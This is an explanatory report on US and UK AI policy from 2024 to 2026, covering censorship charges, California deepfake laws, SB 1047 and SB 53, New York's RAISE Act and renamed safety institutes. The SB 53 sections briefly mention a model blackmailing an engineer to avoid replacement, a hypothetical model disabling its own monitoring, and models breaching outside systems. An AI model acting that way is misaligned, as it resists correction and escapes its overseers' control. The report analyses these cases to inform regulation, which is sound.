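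The bill's sponsors included the Republicans Todd Young, Marsha Blackburn and Roger Wicker, and the committee approved it by voice vote. The committee also accepted an amendment from Cruz against federal guidance that AI systems should be "designed in an equitable way". According to MeriTalk, the amendment would have barred guidance that one race or sex is inherently superior or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. The full Senate never voted on the bill, so neither the institute's statutory basis nor the amendment became law.

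That autumn Cruz targeted outside organizations, and his censorship charge came to cover work that had almost nothing to do with speech. In September, he asked the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to explain its part in drafting Order 14110 and to list its federal grants relating to misinformation or AI, under a headline about the "Censorship Agenda" of Vice President Kamala Harris (summarized in the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, 2024). In November, he asked the Justice Department to investigate the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit that was about to co-host a conference on safety frameworks for the most advanced models. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he warned that adopting European AI policies would also import Europe's "censorship capabilities".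 His evidence included the Centre's influence on a NIST draft about misuse of powerful models, which mainly concerned weapons and cyberattacks.

House Republicans made two different accusations about AI and censorship. In February 2024, they reported that the National Science Foundation had paid universities and nonprofits to develop AI tools for finding and countering misinformation, which they called "AI-powered censorship and propaganda tools". In a second report that December, "Censorship's Next Frontier", they worried that the government would control what AI models produce. Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the subcommittee responsible, presents both as parts of a single campaign (Hageman, in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*).

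### "Information integrity" as an official risk

The critics' main example among federal AI documents was NIST's Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), published five days before Cruz's speech. It applies NIST's voluntary risk framework to systems that produce text, images and sound, and names twelve risks. One, "information integrity", covers the danger that AI makes it easier to produce content that "may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction" or that serves large disinformation campaigns. Another is "harmful bias or homogenization". Most of the others, including help with chemical and biological weapons, leaks of personal data, weak cybersecurity and copyright infringement, have little to do with political opinion.

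AI 600-1 let developers choose how to respond to the information-integrity risk. They could mark images as AI-made or train a chatbot to admit when it is unsure, neither of which would require a view on any political question. They could also have the chatbot refuse to write things the company considered misinformation, which is what the critics feared. Leaving the choice to developers made the document harmless as a legal instrument but easy to attack, since nothing in it ruled out such refusals.

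Cruz's committee went further, arguing in its 2025 report that the profile was "not merely guidance". According to the committee, the administration required companies that had signed the White House pledge to submit to tests under ARIA, a NIST program. The report cites press releases, a draft test plan and NIST guidelines for this, none of which creates a legal duty. A defender of the committee could fairly answer that platforms had no legal duty to obey the White House either, yet some gave in.

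The critics' best argument is a prediction that an AI safety agency with the power to test for "harmful" outputs could drift beyond its original job, as CISA did. CISA began with a narrow job that both parties supported, and within about two years it was relaying complaints about social media posts. The prediction doesn't depend on finding an AI rule that already restricted speech, though Biden's order had already stretched red-teaming beyond the technical flaws that security engineers look for. Because a few companies supply most of the AI models people use, one unannounced change could affect far more speech than removing a post, without anyone noticing what was missing.

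Defenders reply that most of the work was never about political speech. Order 14110's only binding demand on frontier developers concerned matters like biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the budget office, in its memo on government AI, classed the suppression of protected speech as a danger to rights. This is correct for 2024, but it doesn't quite answer the prediction about what vague words would permit later. A better answer is to define the harm so narrowly that an official has no room to judge opinions, but Cruz's committee was not ready to trust even a renamed agency. In its 2025 report, the committee asks Congress to pass speech protections covering CAISI, the former AI Safety Institute, before considering any new AI regulation. The Trump administration acted more directly, telling NIST to remove "misinformation" from its framework.

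### California's election deepfake acts in court

Courts could soon test the censorship charge against laws that did restrict AI-made political content. In July 2024, Christopher Kohls, a YouTuber who calls himself "Mr. Reagan", posted a parody advertisement in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her the "ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom of California cited the video when he signed a bill against election deepfakes in September, although the Los Angeles Times (2024) pointed out that legislators had introduced the bill in February. Kohls sued the day Newsom signed it.

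The table compares that act, AB 2839, and its companion AB 2655 with two laws that took narrower approaches.

| Law | Duty | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2839 (California, 2024) | Nobody may knowingly distribute materially deceptive election content in the 120 days before an election; parody needs a label | Private lawsuits for damages or removal | A judge blocked most of it in October 2024 and barred its enforcement against the plaintiffs permanently in August 2025 |
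| AB 2655 (California, 2024) | Large platforms must remove or label election deepfakes that users report | Lawsuits to compel compliance | The same judge struck it down in August 2025 |
| SB 942 (California, 2024) | Large AI providers must embed provenance data in images, video and audio, and offer a free detection tool | $5,000 per violation, counted daily | An amendment moved the start date from January to August 2, 2026 |
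| TAKE IT DOWN Act (federal, 2025) | Platforms must remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request | Federal Trade Commission; separate criminal penalties for people who publish the images | Criminal part in force since May 2025; platforms had until May 19, 2026 to comply |

AB 2839 let almost anyone who saw a deceptive post sue the person who had shared it, as Engadget's *Judge blocks new California law barring distribution of election-related AI deepfakes* explained. A spokesman for Newsom's office told Fortune (2024) that satire "remains alive and well in California". But in October 2024, Judge John Mendez called the act "a hammer instead of a scalpel", a phrase quoted in the headline of Mealey's *Judge Grants Injunction* (2024). In his final ruling in *Kohls v. Bonta*, he held that the act "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker", as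 quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). The act covered fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, so a flattering fake of the same candidate would have been lawful.

Bloomberg Law's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported that Mendez accepted that election integrity is a compelling interest but found that California could have pursued it while restricting speech less. He also objected to compelled labels on parody. Legal Insurrection's *California’s “Deepfake” Election Ad Ban Is Unconstitutional, Federal Court Rules* (2025) reported that his order protects only the people and companies who sued. The law remains on the books, although any other defendant could cite the ruling.

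Unlike the other act, AB 2655 failed because federal law preempted it. The law professor Eric Goldman had expected it to share the other act's constitutional defects, because it covered the same vague category of content and required platforms to take complaints from anyone (Goldman (2024)). Musk's company X joined the challenge, and in August 2025 Mendez ruled for the challengers, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reported. He relied on Section 230, the 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and did not reach the First Amendment, according to Particle's *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban*. The ruling is therefore not a finding that the act was censorship.

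### Provenance and consent

SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, addresses some of the same concerns about deception without requiring anyone to decide what is true. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must embed hidden data in each image, video or sound file, as far as is technically feasible, recording the company, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also give users the option of a visible label. A satirist can decline the label to avoid spoiling the joke, and anyone who suspects a fake can still check the file with the company's detection tool. The act does not cover text. The 2025 amendment, AB 853, also requires large platforms, from January 2027, to show users the provenance data in files and camera makers, from 2028, to offer to embed such data.

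The TAKE IT DOWN Act is harder to reconcile with the censorship critique, because Cruz wrote it with the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and it requires platforms to delete content. In his July 2024 speech, Cruz presented it as the right kind of AI law, "a tailored solution to a real problem". AB 2655 also relied on complaints and removals, but under Cruz's act removal depends on whether the person in an intimate image consented to its publication, so platforms need not judge whether a political claim is false. The removal duty covers real photographs as well as AI-made ones. Congress can also impose duties on platforms that Section 230 would bar states from imposing.

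Cruz's act carries some of the censorship risk he saw elsewhere. A platform has only 48 hours to judge a removal request. It faces penalties for leaving an image up but not for wrongly taking one down, and civil-liberties groups warned that people would use the process against lawful material. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". The act imposes duties on people who publish the images and platforms that host them, but not on the company whose model generated a fake.

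## 2024 to 2026: how California and New York rewrote frontier AI safety as transparency

California's argument over the most powerful AI models was about liability rather than censorship, and both sides claimed to favor safety. On September 29, 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for the veto while calling efforts to promote AI safety "critical". Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same author, San Francisco Democrat Scott Wiener, with "transparency" in its title instead of "safe and secure". The law requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report truthfully.

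### SB 1047 softens before the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a company had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol" setting out its tests and safeguards. Before releasing the model or using it commercially, the company had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the company could not release the model.

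An earlier version, from June 2024, was stricter. It required the protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk, and it required developers to send yearly certifications to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) argued that these requirements were "not onerous" because they applied only to models costing over $100 million and developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

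In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, defined reasonable care in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, the usual test in injury lawsuits. Calvin said the reason for the change was that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The wording would have mattered most to a company that tested diligently and still missed something. Such a company could plausibly show it had taken reasonable care, but would have had more trouble showing its tests had provided reasonable assurance.

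Wiener also removed the Frontier Model Division and the threat of perjury charges, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The bill became stricter in other respects before it passed. Companies would have had to publish redacted versions of their protocols, and yearly independent audits would have begun in 2026 rather than 2028.

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, still opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), opponents misdescribed the perjury clause, the shutdown duty (which they called a "kill switch") and the range of developers covered. The Assembly committee had explained in June that the shutdown duty applied only to models a developer controlled, so downloaded open models would not contain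 a switch.

The objection that reasonable care had no settled meaning for frontier AI is harder to answer. A driver can consult the traffic code and a century of court decisions, but an AI developer might have learned whether it had tested enough only after a disaster, from a judge or jury. The bill gave courts four factors to consider, none of them conclusive: the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company investigated the risks.

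### Newsom's objections and the working group

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to regulating models by size. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

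Newsom then asked a group of experts to work out an approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Their report, published in June 2025, started from the fact that developers know far more than anyone else about their models' abilities and risks. It cited tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer. The experts advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model poses beyond what people can already do with older tools such as search engines. They also favored incident reporting, independent evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

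A transparency law suited a governor who wanted more evidence. Legislators may write useless rules if they act early, but waiting for proof could mean acting too late. A disclosure law lets them collect evidence in the meantime.

But SB 53 did little to fix the faults Newsom had found in SB 1047. It uses the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a dangerous model has even fewer duties than it would have had under SB 1047. The working group had cautioned against ordinary thresholds based on company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. Business groups quoted that warning when they opposed SB 53. Newsom signed the bill anyway, perhaps because a badly placed threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires disclosure than in one that creates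 liability.

### Protocols become frameworks

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded it to cover transparency, and his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credited the working group's principle of "trust, but verify". The expanded bill still used the vocabulary of SB 1047. According to a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), large developers would have had to publish a "safety and security protocol" and, from 2030, have independent auditors check each year whether they followed it.

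In early September, Wiener narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the changes, including "recasting safety and security protocols as frontier AI frameworks". The enacted law defines a frontier AI framework in the same words the July bill used for a safety and security protocol: "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". But the July bill required a company to describe its tests and safeguards "in specific detail", while the enacted law requires it to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, which leaves more room for generalities.

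The committee also recorded the "collapsing" of one definition into another, which removed a class of misuse. In July, the bill required a catastrophic risk to involve a "dangerous capability" and listed those capabilities separately, including the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". When Wiener merged the list into the definition of catastrophic risk, the new text omitted assistance, and the act now counts only cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The definition would probably exclude the risk of a criminal gang directing a model step by step in an attack on a power grid, however great the damage. SB 1047 had expressly covered models that gave precise instructions for such attacks. The merger did widen the definition in one way, by lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

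The September amendments also removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took away the attorney general's power to redefine which companies the law covered. Companies would send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, rather than publish the assessments. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill. The working group's advice cannot explain all of these changes, because the experts had emphasized independent evaluation, which the amendments eliminated.

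### "Critical harm" and "catastrophic risk"

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) specifies in its definitions much of what SB 1047 left to a general standard of care.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (law since 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Short title | Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
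| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing over $10 million | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning; no minimum cost |
| Companies | Any developer of such a model | Any such developer for basic duties; over $500 million in annual revenue for the rest |
| Central term | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
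| Casualties | "Mass casualties", with no number | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in a single incident |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion in a single incident |
| Weapons | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties | Expert-level help in creating or releasing one |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Attacks on any target, but only without meaningful human oversight |
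| Other crimes by a model | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, committed with limited human oversight | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | No separate entry | Evading the control of the developer or user |
| Anything else | Other grave harms of comparable severity | Nothing |

SB 53 has no catch-all, so developers can better predict what it covers, but it does not cover a disaster that nobody thought to list. It also excludes risks from information publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and declines in share value. Neither bill's definition mentions bias, misinformation or election interference, so there is little support in either text for the charge that safety law was a cover for policing speech.

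SB 53 nonetheless gives legal form to one of the more speculative concerns of AI safety research, that a model might deceive the people who made it. Companies must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
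- a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Deception is the only kind of incident that a company must report even if it has caused no harm. The duty does not apply when the model was in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". In September, the Assembly committee described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 showed an intent to blackmail an engineer after being told that the engineer was having an affair and was about to replace it. A developer would not have to report that result, because the researchers set up the situation to see what the model would do. If a model in ordinary use inside the company switched off its own monitoring and hid the fact, the developer might well have to report it. The July version of the bill did not yet require that the deception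 increase catastrophic risk, so it would have covered minor deceptions too.

### Duties, deadlines and sums

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety document | Safety and security protocol, in place before training | Published frontier AI framework, for large developers |
| Revisions | Yearly review; publication within 30 days of a material change | The same, with a published justification |
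| Standard of care | Reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | None |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed with a transparency report published before or at release |
| Shutdown | Ability to shut down promptly the training and all copies the developer controls | None |
| Independent audit | Every year from January 1, 2026 | None; the framework describes the use of outside assessors |
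| Signed statement of compliance | Every year, and within 30 days of first release or commercial use | None |
| Internal use | Same assessment and safeguards as for release | Risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
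| Protected whistleblowers | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Penalties for developers | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, if a violation causes harm or imminent risk; also damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Operators of computing clusters | Identify customers who could train a covered model and keep records for seven years; fines up to $50,000, then $100,000, and $10 million in total for related violations | None |
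| Changes to thresholds | State agency rules, approved by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models | Yearly recommendations to the legislature, due from January 1, 2027 |

SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down. In July 2025, the Assembly committee proposed requiring them only to disclose whether they could, and by September that proposal was gone too. The only trace of reasonable care is in the findings, where the California Legislature states that "collective safety" will depend partly on developers "taking due care". Because this is a finding, the attorney general could not sue a company for ignoring it.

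California's whistleblower clauses offer some strong protections, but only to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must give these staff an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that protected reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Employees in other roles can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a legal violation. That law may not help if the danger is serious but breaks no law, which is the case the working group had wanted legislators to consider. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments for narrowing who qualified.

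Another weakness is that the act requires every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report and disclose critical incidents, but sets civil penalties only for large ones. A developer with $400 million in revenue therefore faces no civil penalty under the act for ignoring these duties, although the whistleblower chapter lets its employees sue over retaliation.

### A skipped test under both bills

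Suppose a company with $3 billion in revenue spends $400 million on the computing power to train a model. Its published safety document promises that outside experts will check, before every release, whether the model can carry out a cyberattack unaided. The company falls behind schedule and skips the check. A few weeks after release, the model, running unsupervised for a customer, disables a regional power grid, causing $1.2 billion in damage but injuring no one.

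Under SB 1047, the company would have broken its duty to implement the protocol as written. The attorney general could also have cited the skipped check as evidence that the company released the model without reasonable care. To collect the penalty, the state would have had to show that a violation caused the damage or created an imminent threat to public safety. The company could have replied that the experts would have found nothing. If the state won, the penalty could have reached $40 million, or 10 percent of the computing cost, and a court could have added damages and ordered changes.

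Under SB 53, the state's case is much easier to prove, but the penalties are much smaller. The attorney general needs to show only that the company promised a check and did not do it, because failing to follow one's own framework is a violation whatever the consequences. That violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million. The company could face up to another $1 million if its transparency report falsely said that the experts had done their work, and up to $1 million more if it failed to report the attack within 15 days. The utility could still sue for negligence, because SB 53 leaves existing legal rights alone, and its lawyers would presumably show the jury the company's published promise.

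Small changes to the story reverse the comparison. If the model had never attacked anything, SB 53 would still allow a penalty for the skipped check, while SB 1047 would allow none unless the omission had created an imminent threat. If the company had never promised the check, it would have broken no promise under SB 53, but SB 1047 would still have required the check if a careful developer would have run it. Damage of $700 million would have been a critical harm under SB 1047 but below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, so the company would probably not have had to report it.

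SB 53 therefore gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, since a company that addresses all ten subjects but promises little has little to violate. The act discourages this by making the framework public, so that customers and rivals can see how thin it is, and by requiring a company that weakens its framework to explain why. In a letter that the Assembly committee printed, Anthropic argued that without such a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programs. It preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Anthropic had already published its own framework, so it would have less work to do to comply than a rival that had not.

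Business groups thought even this went too far. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations wrote that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes before being penalized. They also argued that quarterly reports on internal use were unnecessary and could expose sensitive information to hackers. Their objection to the reports seems stronger than their objection to the fine, since $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that makes over $500 million, and the act already adjusts the fine to the severity of the violation.

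### New York keeps the word "safety" and changes the duties

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York had already passed a bill much closer to SB 1047. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required them to put safeguards in place against such harm and to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

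Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She also used the memo to promise a new office to receive incident reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

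The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) repealed the original provisions and replaced them with definitions taken almost word for word from SB 53. It also copied SB 53's legislative finding that AI could improve "wildfire forecasting and prevention".

| Subject | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million, or a smaller model trained from such a model at a cost of over $5 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
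| Main companies covered | Over $100 million spent in total on computing power to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | Critical harm: at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion |
| Safety document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Release | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed with a transparency report; large developers must also have a disclosure statement on file |
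| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |

New York's act is still called the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, but it no longer includes the duty to prevent unreasonable risks. California had removed both that duty and the word "safety" in the title. The outcome for developers is nearly the same in both states, despite the difference in titles.

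New York's law differs from California's in several ways. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, which restores some of the precision that Wiener had given up. Large developers must file a disclosure statement every two years that names their main owners, and pay a share of the costs of the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Operating without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so its duties could grow without another vote in the legislature, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes. The amended act, unlike California's law, has no whistleblower chapter, and neither did the version that passed in 2025.

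New York legislators have since tried to restore some of what the amendments left out. *S. 10456*, introduced in the State Senate in May 2026, would set minimum standards for frameworks. Another Senate bill, *S. 10373*, would have an outside verifier examine developers' redactions and check whether their public statements about catastrophic risk match the verifier's findings. Together, the bills would address two of the main weaknesses of the California model, which lets a company promise almost nothing and be the only judge of whether it has kept its promises.

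Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. In September, Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the act had not covered a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. The act's definitions make such a gap likely. A model's break-in to another company's computers counts as a reportable loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The intrusion could still be reportable if it caused more than $1 billion in damage, or if the model deceived its own developer in a way that showed a greater catastrophic risk.

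The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have covered more cases, because it counted loss of control that damaged property. SB 1047 might have covered even more, because it required a report whenever a model's unrequested behavior demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published in November, takes a more favorable view of the law's design. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group, co-wrote it. It argues that SB 53 sensibly trusts companies to devise their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check the companies' claims. It also warns that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and entering outside databases without permission. Newsom had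 asked for this kind of evidence in 2024, and it bears on whether disclosure is still enough.

Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the checking works, because incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Until then, the public must rely mainly on the companies' own frameworks and transparency reports. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and there have been several attempts in Washington to preempt it.

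Attorney General Rob Bonta, the only official who can sue for the act's civil penalties, has asked for a stronger law. By early December 2026, he and a state senator had introduced a bill to slow the development of AI and manage its risks. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* called the bill's measures "speed limits".

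## 2025: federal agencies drop the word "safety"

Three days after revoking Order 14110, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register (2025)). The word "safe" appears in the new order only where it cites the title of Order 14110. "Bias" appears once, in a statement of purpose that calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" without defining either phrase.

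Trump's order bound only officials. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions taken under Biden's order that a review found stood in the way of the new policy. Trump's advisers had 180 days to write an action plan, and OMB had 60 days to revise its memos on using and buying AI. Trump did not mention the US AI Safety Institute in the order, which the Commerce Department had set up inside NIST under Biden. But Congress had never given the institute a statute of its own, so the new administration could rename, shrink or close it.

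### Vance in Paris

On February 11, 2025, Vice President Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he would talk about "AI opportunity," not AI safety, which had been the theme of the 2023 summit in Britain. He argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies and paralyze a promising technology. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes these reasons approvingly and adds that if regulation weakened American companies, China could gain more influence over technology and speech around the world.

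Vance said he did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window", according to The Daily Signal (2025), a conservative news site. He complained that too much caution stifles innovation and encourages ideological censorship, and gave the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. So he was using "safety" in its social media sense as well as its engineering sense.

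The speech imposed no duties, but the institute's staff had reason to worry. Axios (2025) reported that none of them had been invited to Paris. About a week later, the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees. The firings are weaker evidence of hostility to safety work than the lack of invitations, because the administration was dismissing probationary staff across the government. Most of the institute's employees were on probation simply because the institute was new.

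Many of the companies the institute tested wanted to keep it. In late 2024, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others asked Congress to fund it and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2025) that eliminating the institute "would do nothing to make U.S. AI companies more competitive".

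### Britain swaps "safety" for "security"

Britain dropped the word first. On February 14, three days after Vance spoke, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* promised that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and that its work "won't change".

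Those promises are compatible only if the institute had done little work on bias. When it launched in 2023, its stated goal was to "explore all the risks", according to eWeek, and the government had listed biased outputs among the things it might test. But its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. The renaming seems to have removed bias from the institute's remit without changing its work much.

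Kyle (2025) explained the change ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department would handle bias through other programs, including one that funds technical and social remedies for discrimination. The institute would test both open and closed models and work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. Kyle also warned that danger might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. Britain's version of "security" therefore still covered loss of control, which researchers usually treat as a safety problem.

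Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned that officials might apply "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and approve systems for military use before they were ready (Khlaaf, 2025). She wanted evaluators insulated from industry partnerships. The government had announced the new name and a partnership with Anthropic in the same press release, although that agreement was mainly about using AI in public services and science.

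### NIST's partners get new instructions

In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent new terms to members of the AI Safety Institute Consortium, the companies, universities and nonprofits that worked with the institute. The terms no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST wanted from members, and instead asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". NIST also dropped a request for tools to trace the origin of digital content. Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April, Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

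Under these terms, a university could still study fairness with its own money. But the terms made clear what the government wanted from a joint project, and a researcher hoping to stay in the consortium would have had good reason to describe the same work differently. The new priority was also hard to turn into an experiment, because neither Trump's order nor the reported terms included a test for ideological bias.

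### The institute becomes CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He gave no examples, and the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone, since companies joined its tests voluntarily and could ignore its guidance. Lutnick may have feared that companies would come to be expected to follow voluntary standards, as Senator Cruz's committee later argued about NIST's generative AI guidance.

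In late 2024, before Lutnick took office, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*. A Republican who wanted to save the testing program could defend a center for reliability more easily than an institute whose name his party's vice president had mocked.

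NIST's consortium and an international network of similar institutes followed. The table compares the work of each body before and after its renaming.

| Body | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute; CAISI since June 2025 | Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release; feedback on safety; mostly probationary staff in early 2025 | Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; tests of foreign models for back doors and covert influence |
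| UK AI Safety Institute; AI Security Institute since February 2025 | A mandate to explore all risks; joint tests with the US institute | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime and loss of control, but not bias; a new criminal misuse team |
| AI Safety Institute Consortium; NIST AI Consortium since May 2026 | More than 280 organizations, working on guidelines and standards for measurement | Six task groups on testing, documentation, and chemical and biological security, among other subjects; members sign amended agreements |
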